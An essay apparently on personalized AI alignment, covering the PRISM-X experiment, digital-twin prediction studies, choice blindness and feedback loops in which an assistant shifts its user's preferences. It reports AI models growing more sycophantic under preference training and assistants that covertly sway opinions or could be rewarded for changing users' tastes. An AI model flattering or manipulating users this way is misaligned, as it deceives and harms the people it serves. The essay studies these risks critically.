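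Shapira and colleagues conjecture that annotators may prefer answers that agree with the person who wrote the prompt, either out of politeness or because they share that person's false belief. If shared beliefs matter, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues did not test this, but it applies to personalized alignment when a user like the manager does both. If she asks whether a contract allows her to cancel and is wrong about what it says, she is also the only person rating the answer.

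Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty should be just large enough to keep agreement from becoming more common than in the original model. In the flattery example, subtracting 0.3 from the score of every flattering reply would hold the share of such replies at 30%. The penalty prevents training from increasing flattery but doesn't remove what was already there. They derived it mathematically and did not test it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

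To apply the penalty, a developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. Someone can check a belief about the contract by reading the cancellation clause. But if the manager asks whether her last email was too harsh, there may be no established answer to check her belief against, and a penalty for agreeing with her would also penalize the assistant when she is right.

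## What models gain from one person's data

If a person's feedback contains both slips and steady biases, a model trained on it may learn little that it could not have learned from anyone else's. The most direct test so far is the PRISM-X experiment. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated AI answers for PRISM in 2023. About 22 months after giving those ratings, these people compared four models, including one trained on their own ratings, without knowing which was which.

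Participants talked to all four models side by side, once on each of four topics: anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject, and their emotional wellbeing, which the original study had not covered. Each time, they wrote one prompt, read the four replies and picked their favorite. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes before ranking and rating the models.

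The models were variants of Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta has released:

- The base model was the 8-billion-parameter version as Meta released it.
- For the pooled model, the researchers trained the base model on all the PRISM ratings with ordinary DPO.
- For the personal model, they used the same ratings but also told the model who had given each one.
- The prompted model had no PRISM training. Its instructions described the participant, either with demographic facts alone or with those facts, the participant's own statement of how an AI should behave, and a GPT-4o summary of their past choices. Half of these versions used a larger model with 70 billion parameters.

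### A vector for each person

The personal model uses P-DPO, a method Li and colleagues proposed in 2024. It gives each person a set of numbers that the model processes before the prompt, as if they were ten extra words. Training adjusts these numbers along with the model.

Learning ten whole "words" from one person's few ratings would invite overfitting, so everyone shares the same building blocks. There are ten of them, V₁ to V₁₀, and a person's vector is a weighted sum:

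e = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₀V₁₀

Only the ten weights are specific to the individual, which makes it feasible to learn them from a small amount of feedback, such as the roughly 46 ratings per person in PRISM. It also limits how much the model can adapt. If no mixture of the ten blocks produces one-line replies to suppliers and long ones to friends, the manager's model will not learn that habit, however consistently she rates.

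Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

L = −α ln σ(m_u) − (1 − α) ln σ(m₀)

Here σ(m_u) is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference when given that person's vector, and σ(m₀) is the same probability with a generic vector that represents no particular person. Each m is the difference between two log ratios that appears in the DPO loss. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the two parts of the loss are 0.36 and 0.51. With α = 0.5, as in this experiment, the total is 0.43.

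The model therefore learns from every rating about both that person and people in general. If α were 0, it would learn only about people in general. The model can also use the generic vector for a person it has no data on.

### A small lead over the pooled model

The table shows participants' first choices, which exclude trials with technical errors, and their verdicts after the full conversations. The last three columns compare each model with the base model.

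| Model | First choice | Odds of being ranked first | Rating (points out of 100) | Price offered per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.70 | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Training on people's ratings clearly helped, including in the conversations about wellbeing. Using information about who gave each rating added much less. The pooled model achieved three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. In the trials where people picked one of these two models first, they picked the personal model 53% of the time. Kirk and colleagues estimate that, after the full conversations, the personal model would beat the pooled model in 51% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

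The 1.46-point gap in ratings was statistically significant, but this result depends on how technical failures are handled. About 6.7% of conversations included an error message in place of a reply, and the pooled model had more of these failures than the others. The main analysis adjusts for them statistically. The appendix also gives results that imply a gap of 0.90 points without the affected conversations, 0.68 without the affected trials, and 0.41 without the affected participants. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The personal model's lead in first choices did not shrink in the same way, though it narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple comparisons.

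### Length and flattery

The researchers asked every model to keep its replies to about 50 words, but first replies averaged 355 characters for the two trained models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. People favored longer replies, and each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen first by 1.57.

Among first replies of equal length, the pooled model had no detectable advantage over the base model (odds of 1.02), and the personal model had a small one (1.14). Kirk and colleagues conclude that adapting to the individual does more than lengthen replies. The first choices support this, but in the final rankings the two trained models tied at 1.19 once length was held constant. The adjusted rankings are harder to interpret because people may talk longer with a model they like, so adjusting for the length of a whole conversation can remove part of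 a real preference.

The trained models also differed in manner. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations on several traits from 1 to 10. The trained models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. The personal model had the highest average on all three.

Participants gave higher ratings to responses with more of each trait, even after adjustment for length. Each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.2 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the differences between models suggests that specificity accounts for about 2.2 points of the trained models' advantage, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These estimates are rough because nobody varied the traits experimentally, but they are consistent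 with a shared preference for flattery, which training on individuals would not remove.

### Which model felt personalized

After the first replies, participants also picked the reply that felt "most personalised to me". Only the personal and prompted models had any information about them. If participants could sense that information, they should have picked these two models more often than the others.

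People usually chose the same reply as the one they liked most and the one that felt most personalized. The two choices matched in 79.4% of trials, compared with about 26% if they had been unrelated. The personal model came first, the pooled model second and the prompted model last, but the personal model's lead over the pooled model could easily be due to chance.

Longer conversations did not change the order. Participants rated how likely each model was to have knowledge of their preferences and be personalized to them. The pooled model scored 5.5 points above the base model, which had no information about them. The prompted model scored 3.9 points below the base model, even though it had their profile in its instructions. In a separate question, 71% of participants said they could tell the models apart.

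The simplest explanation is that people judged personalization by how much they liked a reply. That is partly reasonable, since a reply that suits someone's tastes is personalized in one sense. The Barnum effect could also contribute, since a specific, friendly answer may feel personal to almost anyone.

Length probably explains much of the prompted model's last place. Its first replies were a quarter shorter than the trained models', which left less room for the details that make a reply seem tailored. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted first choices for length, the prompted model did about as well as the base model (odds of 0.98). They adjusted choices of the reply people liked, but people so often picked the same reply as the tailored one that the result likely holds for both judgments.

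The instructions may have hidden the personalization too. The version with the fuller profile told the model to answer "without mentioning anything about the user description". A model that followed this instruction could tailor its answer to the person's tastes but could not refer to them. The other version included only facts such as age, education and employment, which may reveal little about how a person likes to be answered. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used fairly small models and did not optimize the instructions, so prompting probably works better with stronger models.

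These explanations account for the prompted model's results, but they do not make the feeling of personalization a better measure. The pooled model's replies contained nothing learned specifically about the reader, but they were long enough to please. A company that asked users whether the pooled model seemed to know them would have received an encouraging answer.

### Agreeing with an old statement

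To check whether outdated information could explain the prompted model's poor performance, Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own statements from 2023. Although the share of participants using AI daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, 92% agreed that their statement still represented their preferences. The researchers take this as support for using the old statements.

Participants could then edit the text until it reflected their current views, and 248 of the 530 (46.8%) did. Since 488 had agreed with the statement, at least 206 people changed a statement they had agreed with. Some only corrected the spelling or phrasing, while others added exceptions or dropped a rule. Among those who made changes, the average edit was 121 characters.

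The 92% is weak evidence of stability because the survey told participants that the text was their own earlier answer, and people in the choice-blindness surveys often defended answers presented that way even when the answers had been reversed. Nobody altered the PRISM statements, so most participants may well have been right. But many would probably also have agreed with a moderately different text. Some might even have accepted a stranger's statement, since the statements often ask for things that few people would reject, such as accuracy, politeness and a lack of bias.

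The edits have a similar weakness. When the researchers sorted the statements into 20 themes, only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. But anyone who left the text alone counted as having the same preferences as before, whether they had reread it carefully or just wanted to finish the survey. Asking people to write a new statement before they saw the old one would have shown more about whether their preferences had changed.

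### Twins scored against real answers

PRISM-X measured whether people liked a model. To test separately how well a model could predict people, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. When it read the participant's actual conversations and ranked the four models, its overall results correlated almost perfectly with the human ones (0.99). But it identified the individual's favorite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings, given minutes apart, agreed on a favorite 68.8% of the time.

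Research on digital twins has found the same combination of good averages and poor individual predictions. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (2025), an earlier version of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues built twins of American adults from their answers to about 500 questions on background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, and compared 164 outcomes.

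Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If the person answers 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the twin answers 60, the accuracy is 0.85. Random answers scored 0.629, so the twins' average of 0.748 is less impressive than it looks next to the 0.817 that people scored when repeating their own answers to other questions. Twins given only 14 demographic facts did about as well as those with the full record.

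The full record did help tell people apart. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome. This correlation is high only if people who gave higher answers than others tended to have twins that did too. It averaged 0.197 across outcomes. On one question about lacking control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. As in Park's study, a guess that ignores the individual can already be fairly accurate, which leaves little room for improvement.

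Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used that guess as a baseline for judging language models' predictions in four public datasets. For each question, the baseline prediction was the average answer of the other participants. The scores run from 0 to 100, but only scores in the same row are comparable. The last column shows the share of the variation in people's departures from the average that the model's predictions explained.

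| Dataset | Language model | Average of other people | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 twin studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Repeated questions from the original twin survey | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| A survey on the 2016 US election | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average did better every time, although it used no information about the person. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that had used such simulations. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six reported a comparison with the average.

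The twins' predictions still reflected some differences between individuals, but too weakly to make up for their errors about the average. The predictions from the 19 studies explained 4.4% of the variation. When Ahn and colleagues randomly matched each person with another participant's predictions, the share explained never exceeded 0.04% in 10,000 attempts.

### Noise or missing information

Noisy feedback is an obvious possible explanation for these small gains. People gave inconsistent ratings even within PRISM, and no method can predict random mistakes. The twin survey helps estimate how much this matters, because participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart.

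Ahn and colleagues used the repeated answers to split each person's difference from the average into three parts. Suppose people rate a warm draft 60 on average and the manager rates it 42. Of the 18-point difference, perhaps 4 points come from her tendency to rate everything low, 10 from her dislike of warmth in this kind of email, and 4 from her mood that day. Across 49 real questions, the general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6.4% of the variation, stable reactions to particular questions for 54.8%, and noise for 38.8%.

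A perfect predictor could therefore have explained 61.2% of the variation, and the twins explained 5.3%. The 61.2% already allows for noise, so noise does not explain the gap. The twins did worst on the largest part, people's stable reactions to particular questions. They recovered about a tenth of it, while the same people's earlier answers to those questions recovered 58%.

Some of the shortfall comes from the method. Ahn and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model, ridge regression, to the records behind the twins, and it explained 15.4% of the variation in the repeated questions. The regression had the advantage of learning from how other people had answered the question it was predicting, but the records still clearly contained more than the language model extracted. Neither method explained the other 46 percentage points of stable variation, either because the records lack the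 information or because a simple regression can't find it.

Training the twins on people's answers made their predictions more varied but did not match that variation to the right people. In the 19 studies, the spread of predictions for a typical question rose from 63% to 93% of the real spread, but the twins captured less of people's reactions to particular questions than before. In the social science experiments, a model trained on people's answers explained 7.6% of the variation in studies it was trained on and 0.7% in new ones.

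More data about a person helps mainly when it is relevant to the question. The twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of variation on ten questions about support for policies but only 0.4 on 29 questions of other kinds, though people's reactions were about equally stable for both sets of questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports a similar pattern for personality. Twins given only the earlier answers most closely related to personality predicted it nearly as well as twins given everything, while twins given only demographic facts did poorly.

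Ordinary writing may be even harder to learn from. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's social media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and longer samples did not steadily reduce the errors. Predictions for people with unusually high or low scores often stayed near the middle of the scale. When given the personality scores directly, GPT-4 could often turn them into suitable answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. At least part of its difficulty was therefore in inferring people's traits from their posts.

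This suggests that an assistant would learn more about the manager's emails to suppliers from fifty ratings of such emails than from hundreds of facts about her. But it might learn very little from those ratings about how she writes to her staff.

### Similar tastes

It is less clear how far these results explain why the gain in PRISM-X was small. Noise during the test can't have hidden a large gain. If one choice in five was a slip, the personal model's 53% share against the pooled model would correspond to a true share of about 54.5%. Noise in the original ratings is a more serious possibility, because there were only 46 ratings and errors make each one less informative. The ratings were also nearly two years old, and the 92% agreement with the old statements is weak evidence that people's tastes had stayed the same.

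Kirk and colleagues suggest that people mostly like the same things in an answer, so a model trained on everyone's ratings already suits most individuals. Their pooled model did well, although they had thought that combining ratings from people with contradictory wishes might make it worse for each of them. The shared liking for long, specific and flattering replies also supports this explanation. They also point out that a prompt can reveal its author's tastes. If people who ask about religion tend to want a certain kind of answer, the pooled model can learn to give it without knowing who is asking.

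This is consistent with the twin studies, which found large and stable differences between people in opinions, personality and judgment. Two people who disagree about immigration may both want a clear, well-informed answer to a question about it. The replies in PRISM-X also left little room for individual tastes to matter, because they were short and mostly came from versions of the same small model.

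If similar tastes are the reason, individual training should help most where people differ most. The rankings of how personalized each model felt give a hint of this, since the personal model's advantage over the base model was larger for controversial subjects than for free conversation. But that was one of only a few significant results among many such comparisons, and the corresponding difference in people's preferences was not significant.

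I can't confidently put a number on each cause, but similar tastes and too few ratings seem the most likely explanations for the PRISM-X results. For the twins, the main problem is that the models lack information or fail to use what they have.

No participant in PRISM-X talked to a model using someone else's vector, so the study lacked the comparison that did most to clarify the twin studies. The personal and pooled models differed in training method as well as in access to individual ratings, so even the small gap between them may not come from what the personal model learned about each person. If people liked a stranger's vector as much as their own, the vectors would contain nothing individual that mattered to them. If they preferred their own, and the preference grew with the number of ratings they had given, a shortage of data would better explain the small gap.

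## How a personalized model can change the person it learns from

An assistant that learns from the manager also writes many of the sentences she reads and sends each day. If she keeps accepting replies that are warmer than her own, she may start writing warmer replies herself. The assistant's replies would then match hers better, partly because hers had become more like the assistant's.

### Preferring the face they had turned down

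Most people in the original card experiment missed the swapped photographs, but it did not test whether accepting the wrong face affected later choices. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people, swapping the faces in three of 15 choices. Participants then chose from every pair again, without any swaps.

When participants had received the face they chose, they picked it again 93% of the time. When they had been given the other face instead, they picked their original choice 57% of the time. That rate was 83% if they had noticed the swap and 44% if they hadn't, so people who missed a swap chose the face they had first rejected more often than their original choice.

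The 44% figure probably overstates the effect, because people are more likely to miss a swap when they had little preference, and such choices are less stable anyway. The drop from 93% to 57% avoids this problem because it includes every swap.

A second experiment tested whether people had warmed to the rejected face just because they spent longer looking at it. Some participants held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for people who were given the rejected face as if they had chosen it. Believing they had chosen the face therefore mattered more than seeing it for longer.

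### Political opinions a week later

All of this happened within a single session. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) followed people for a week in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. People rated their agreement with 12 political proposals from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The tablet then displayed four of their ratings, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out and confirmed each rating, while the others also gave reasons for it. Participants in both groups could change any rating, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

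Participants rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and after about a week, before the researchers told them about the trick. The table shows how far their opinions had moved toward the false answers.

| Altered answers | Minutes later (points out of 100) | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| All, compared with unaltered answers | 12–13 | 5–7 |
| Accepted, read out only | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted, with reasons given | 30 | 20 |

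The first row is the safest estimate, because the tablet altered a random selection of answers. But participants decided which alterations to accept, and they had been less confident in the answers where they accepted one. A week later, participants' ratings were on the opposite side from their original ratings for more than 40% of the accepted answers, compared with 12% to 17% of unaltered answers.

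Strandberg and colleagues conclude that giving reasons for a false answer strengthens its effect, but the evidence is weaker than the last two rows suggest. People who had to give reasons corrected more of the altered answers, so the ones they accepted may have been ones they cared less about. Across all altered answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points to the effect measured minutes later, which was not statistically significant in either experiment.

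People's views hardly changed on questions where they corrected the answer. An assistant could also shift the manager's views if it stored a wrong guess about them as something she had said. She would have some reason to believe a record of her own opinions, and Strandberg and colleagues do not consider it irrational to update one's views in this way.

### Does choosing change what people like?

Even an accurate record could change the manager if choosing is enough to change a preference. Psychologists have tested this since 1956 by having people rate some items, choose between two with similar ratings, and rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item usually goes up, and the rating of the rejected one goes down.

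Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that people's ratings can shift toward what they chose even if their tastes don't change. A single rating is a noisy measure of how much someone likes an item. A person who rates A slightly above B but then picks B probably liked B more all along, so their next ratings are likely to move in B's favor.

Experiments with children and monkeys had a related problem. Participants who had chosen A over B later chose between B and a third item, C. Researchers expected half of them to pick C if their tastes had not changed. But only three rankings of the items put A above B, and two of those also put C above B. About two thirds should therefore pick C even if choosing A had no effect on their tastes.

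Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. Half of the students chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the rest chose after it. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second group's choice could not have caused the change in their rankings, because they made it after reranking the prints. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) found an error in the mathematical theorem behind the objection but recovered part of the theorem. The art-print result does not depend on the theorem.

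Later experiments kept people's existing tastes from guiding the choice. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, 2010), 21 people believed they were choosing between vacation destinations flashed on a screen too briefly to see, but the screen had shown only meaningless symbols. They still gave the destinations they thought they had chosen higher ratings than before. In two further experiments, a computer made the choice for other participants, and their ratings did not change. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people's own choices between similar destinations still affected their ratings three years later.

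*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the problem Chen and Risen had identified. On average, choosing changed preferences by 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

But choosing does not always have this effect. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) analyzed the choices of 586 people who played lotteries for real money. Each person first chose between a target lottery and one that was clearly better or clearly worse, then between the target and a new lottery. People who had earlier chosen the target lotteries picked them in an average of 6.05 of eight later choices, compared with 6.02 for people who had earlier rejected them.

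People may change their preferences when they take a choice as evidence of what they like, which would reconcile these results. Someone learns nothing about their tastes by choosing the lottery that obviously pays more, but they might by choosing a vacation or a style of email. If so, the manager could come to believe she likes warm drafts because she approved one, even if she approved it because she was in a hurry.

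### When the assistant suggests the opinion

A writing assistant can also influence people by making some opinions easier to write than others. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. Writers could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them. Among people who saw the suggestions, both the posts and the answers to a later survey moved toward the model's side.

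When people argued strongly against the view GPT-3 was meant to promote, its output began to shift toward their position, so the software inserted a hidden reminder before the last sentence each person had written. The researchers also chose a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views. An ordinary assistant that follows its user's lead would probably have less influence than this one.

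*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to more divisive topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, and most were unaware of the bias in its suggestions.

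In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterward reduced the shift in opinions. Warnings also did not change how often Röttger's writers accepted AI paragraphs that made them sound more extreme. But in the tablet experiments, people's opinions barely changed when they corrected a false answer. Perhaps recognizing that a particular sentence is wrong helps, while knowing that an assistant is generally biased does not.

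### A bias that grows as it is passed on

In these writing experiments, researchers gave the AI its bias, but an assistant trained on people's judgments can also pick up a bias from them and return it in a stronger form. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a task that had correct answers. Fifty people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

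The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these judgments, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups. Other people then did the task, saw the model's answer after giving their own, and could change their mind. Before working with the model, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they began to share its bias even in their first answers, which were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last part of the experiment.

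The model's bias grew because people's judgments were noisy as well as biased. When Glickman and Sharot trained the model on correct answers with a 3-point bias toward "sad", its answers had the same 3-point bias, but when they used random answers with that bias, it answered "sad" every time. If the faces don't help predict the label, a model is right most often when it always gives the more common answer. Random errors in the manager's feedback could therefore make a small bias worse.

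When people took the model's place in the same procedure, nobody's bias increased. People who saw the model's answers but thought they came from a person became more biased, though less than those who knew they were dealing with an AI. Across the experiments, participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

Different people took part at each stage, so the study did not show one person and one model pushing each other further over time. The task also had right answers, and Glickman and Sharot found that people's judgments improved when they worked with an accurate AI. But there may be no right answer to how warm the manager's emails should be.

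### A steady gap and a moving person

A simple model shows what could happen if the manager and her assistant keep learning from each other. Let h be her disposition toward warmth on a scale from 0 to 100, and let m be the assistant's estimate of it. In each round, she moves a fraction a of the way toward the assistant, and it moves a fraction b of the way toward what she reports. Her reports are too warm by β points. The new values are

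h_new = h + a(m − h)

m_new = m + b(h + β − m)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the new gap between them:

(m − h)_new = (1 − a − b)(m − h) + bβ

The gap stops changing when it reaches bβ/(a + b). She moves by a times the gap, so from then on she drifts by abβ/(a + b) per round.

Suppose a = 0.05, b = 0.5 and β = 10, and both start at 40. These numbers are invented for illustration:

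| Round | Manager's disposition | Assistant's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 41.5 | 50.4 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 43.7 | 52.8 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 61.9 | 71.0 | 9.1 |

The gap settles at about 9.1 points while the manager keeps moving by about 0.45 points per round. A developer who checked the assistant against the manager's current emails would see a constant error, and one who checked it against her reports would see a difference of less than a point. The change would show up only in a comparison with emails she wrote before she had the assistant.

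If her reports were unbiased, the drift would stop. If she started at 40 and the assistant started at 70, because most users like warmer emails, both would settle at about 42.7. She would end up a little more like other people, but the assistant would change much more than she would.

Real people also have habits, colleagues and other influences that pull them back. If these return the manager a fraction c of the way to her original level each round, she would settle aβ/c points away from it, which is 10 points if c = 0.05 and 2.5 points if c = 0.2. Some such pull is likely, because the effect of the false political answers faded over a week.

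The number *a* is the least certain. By a rough calculation, participants in the tablet experiments, including those who had corrected the false answer, were on average still about a tenth of the way toward it a week later. But they had seen a large, one-time change to their stated opinion, and none of these studies measured how far a person moves after reading one more slightly warm draft.

### Which changes are welcome

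People also change by learning and reflecting, and an assistant that could never influence anyone would make a poor teacher or adviser. The manager might notice that suppliers reply faster to warm emails and decide to write more of them. Strandberg and colleagues are encouraged, given political polarization, that people can find reasons for positions they did not hold before.

The drift model assumes that the manager always reports 10 points more warmth than she has, however warm she becomes. It can also describe a welcome change if she is instead aiming for a fixed level of 50. Her reports will then stay at 50, she and the assistant will both settle there, and the assistant will have helped her become the writer she wanted to be. The two cases look the same in the first round, when she is at 40 and reports 50.

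*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how to judge an AI system when people's preferences change and the system can influence them. Training methods usually assume that preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues show that this assumption can lead developers to reward a system for changing users in ways those users would not want.

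The difficulty is deciding which preferences should count. Suppose the manager's assistant could spend a year writing either curt or warm replies, and that only the warm ones would change her tastes:

| Her tastes | Score for curt replies | Score for warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Now, and after a year of curt replies | 6 | 3 |
| After a year of warm replies | 4 | 9 |

The user currently prefers curt replies, and if her tastes stayed the same, she would rate them 6 at the end of the year. If the assistant wrote warm replies instead, her tastes would change and she would rate those 9. An assistant whose goal is to make her as satisfied as possible at the end of the year should therefore write warm replies, even though this means changing her tastes instead of satisfying her current ones.

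Always using her present tastes would prevent this, but it would also hold her to preferences she might be glad to outgrow. Another option is to use the tastes she would have developed without the assistant, though nobody can observe those directly. A stricter rule allows an influence only if she would prefer it to no influence both before and after her tastes change. That would rule out the warm replies, but also a lesson she dislikes now and would later value. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards and found that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

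They also found that limiting how far ahead a system plans can help, since a system that considers only the next reply has less incentive to change someone. This would not stop the drift in the model above, because that assistant does not plan and only tries to match what the manager reports.

Asking people afterward whether they are happy with a change is not enough either. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, while increasing their trust in the AI and their preference for it. "Reflective endorsement", which judges a course of events by the preferences a person holds at the end, has the same weakness if the assistant helped form those preferences.

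The manager's approval would mean more if it depended on something besides the drafts she had been reading. If a curt assistant would have left her just as pleased with curt emails, her approval shows only that she got used to her assistant. But if she prefers warm replies because suppliers answer them sooner, she has a reason she can check, and checking it could change her mind.

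## How to test and improve a person's feedback

A developer can occasionally ask the manager to write a reply before the assistant shows its draft. Knowing what she writes without a draft would make her approval easier to interpret. Other checks can detect problems that this one misses, such as a habit of approving anything polite.

### Replying before seeing the draft

The assistant could hold back its draft on perhaps one email in twenty until the manager has written her own reply. If she writes a curt reply and then approves a warm draft, her approval did not accurately predict what she would write. One mismatch means little, because she might have written something different on another day, but repeated mismatches across twenty of these tests would be hard to dismiss.

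*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much people's judgments change when they see an AI's answer first. Crowdworkers tagged 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 vaccination with themes from a fixed list. Five people read each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked, while those who saw its suggestions chose 81–87%. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster.

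The suggestions also raised GPT-4's average score against the workers' tags from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect, although its own tags had not changed. A developer who tests an assistant against drafts the user has already reviewed could get similarly inflated scores. The manager may be harder to sway about her own emails than the crowdworkers were about strangers' conversations, because their task had several defensible answers and they had no stake in it.

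Writing an answer before seeing an AI's suggestion protects only that first answer from the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an assessment, saw an AI's recommendation, and then revised their assessment. They gave the recommendation almost as much weight as their own first judgment, whether or not the recommendation was an improvement, and relied on it more under time pressure. A developer who wants to know what the manager would say should therefore save her first reply rather than replace it with her revision.

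The main drawback is that the manager has to write the email she hoped to avoid. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) suggests a compromise for evaluating AI systems, in which people decide what information matters and an AI only checks whether a text contains it. The manager could note "new delivery date, no apology" before opening the draft. This is quicker than writing a reply, but it tests content better than tone.

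### Drafts written for other people

A decoy test measures a person's false acceptance rate. The developer takes old emails with saved replies that the manager wrote unaided, and shows her a mix of draft replies. Some match what she wrote, and others are decoys that the assistant wrote for other people answering the same message. She says whether each draft is what she would have said. Old emails are safer than current ones because she can't accidentally send a decoy.

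Suppose one user accepts 80% of the matching drafts and 50% of the decoys. Out of 100 drafts, half of them matches, he accepts 40 matches and 25 decoys, so 40 of his 65 acceptances are correct. A second user also accepts 80% of matches but only 20% of decoys:

| | Accepts 50% of decoys | Accepts 20% of decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Factor by which one acceptance multiplies the odds of a match | 1.6 | 4 |
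| Chance of a match after an acceptance | 62% | 80% |
| Chance of a match after a rejection | 29% | 20% |
| Independent acceptances needed to go from 50% to 95% | 7 | 3 |

One judgment from the second user carries nearly four times as much information as one from the first, by the standard measure from information theory. A developer who looked only at how often these users accept good drafts would miss this difference and think them equally reliable.

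The test takes many judgments. Even with 40 matches and 40 decoys, the first user's factor of 1.6 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.3. The average PRISM participant gave fewer than 80 judgments in total.

Decoys also have to be believable. If they are longer or clumsier than the matching drafts, the manager can reject them without knowing anything about her own style. If a decoy is so ordinary that she could have written it, accepting it isn't a mistake. The developer has to compare the decoys with her unaided reply and remove any she could have written, but removing every decoy that resembles her reply would make the test too easy.

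In an experiment by Carlson, 56 people tried to pick their own personality profile from a set of three, and 44.6% succeeded, compared with the one in three expected by chance. Carlson also gave sets of three to 50 other people, none of whom had a profile in the set, and they picked the supposedly correct profile 42.0% of the time. The first group's small advantage over chance may therefore have come from luck or from profiles that appealed to everyone. Developers can use the same control by asking a few strangers which draft they would have written.

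Carlson's result doesn't prove that people can't recognize themselves, since the students in *Science versus the stars* did. Carlson's profiles were graphs of 18 scores, which participants may have found hard to read, and the sample was small enough that the true success rate could have been as high as 57%.

### Repeating and rewording questions

Repeating a few comparisons after several days adds little work. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, repeats made up only 75 of the 1,047 judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues match each kind of repetition to a problem: repeating identical questions can reveal non-attitudes, paraphrasing them can reveal constructed preferences, and reordering the options can expose people who settle for the first acceptable one.

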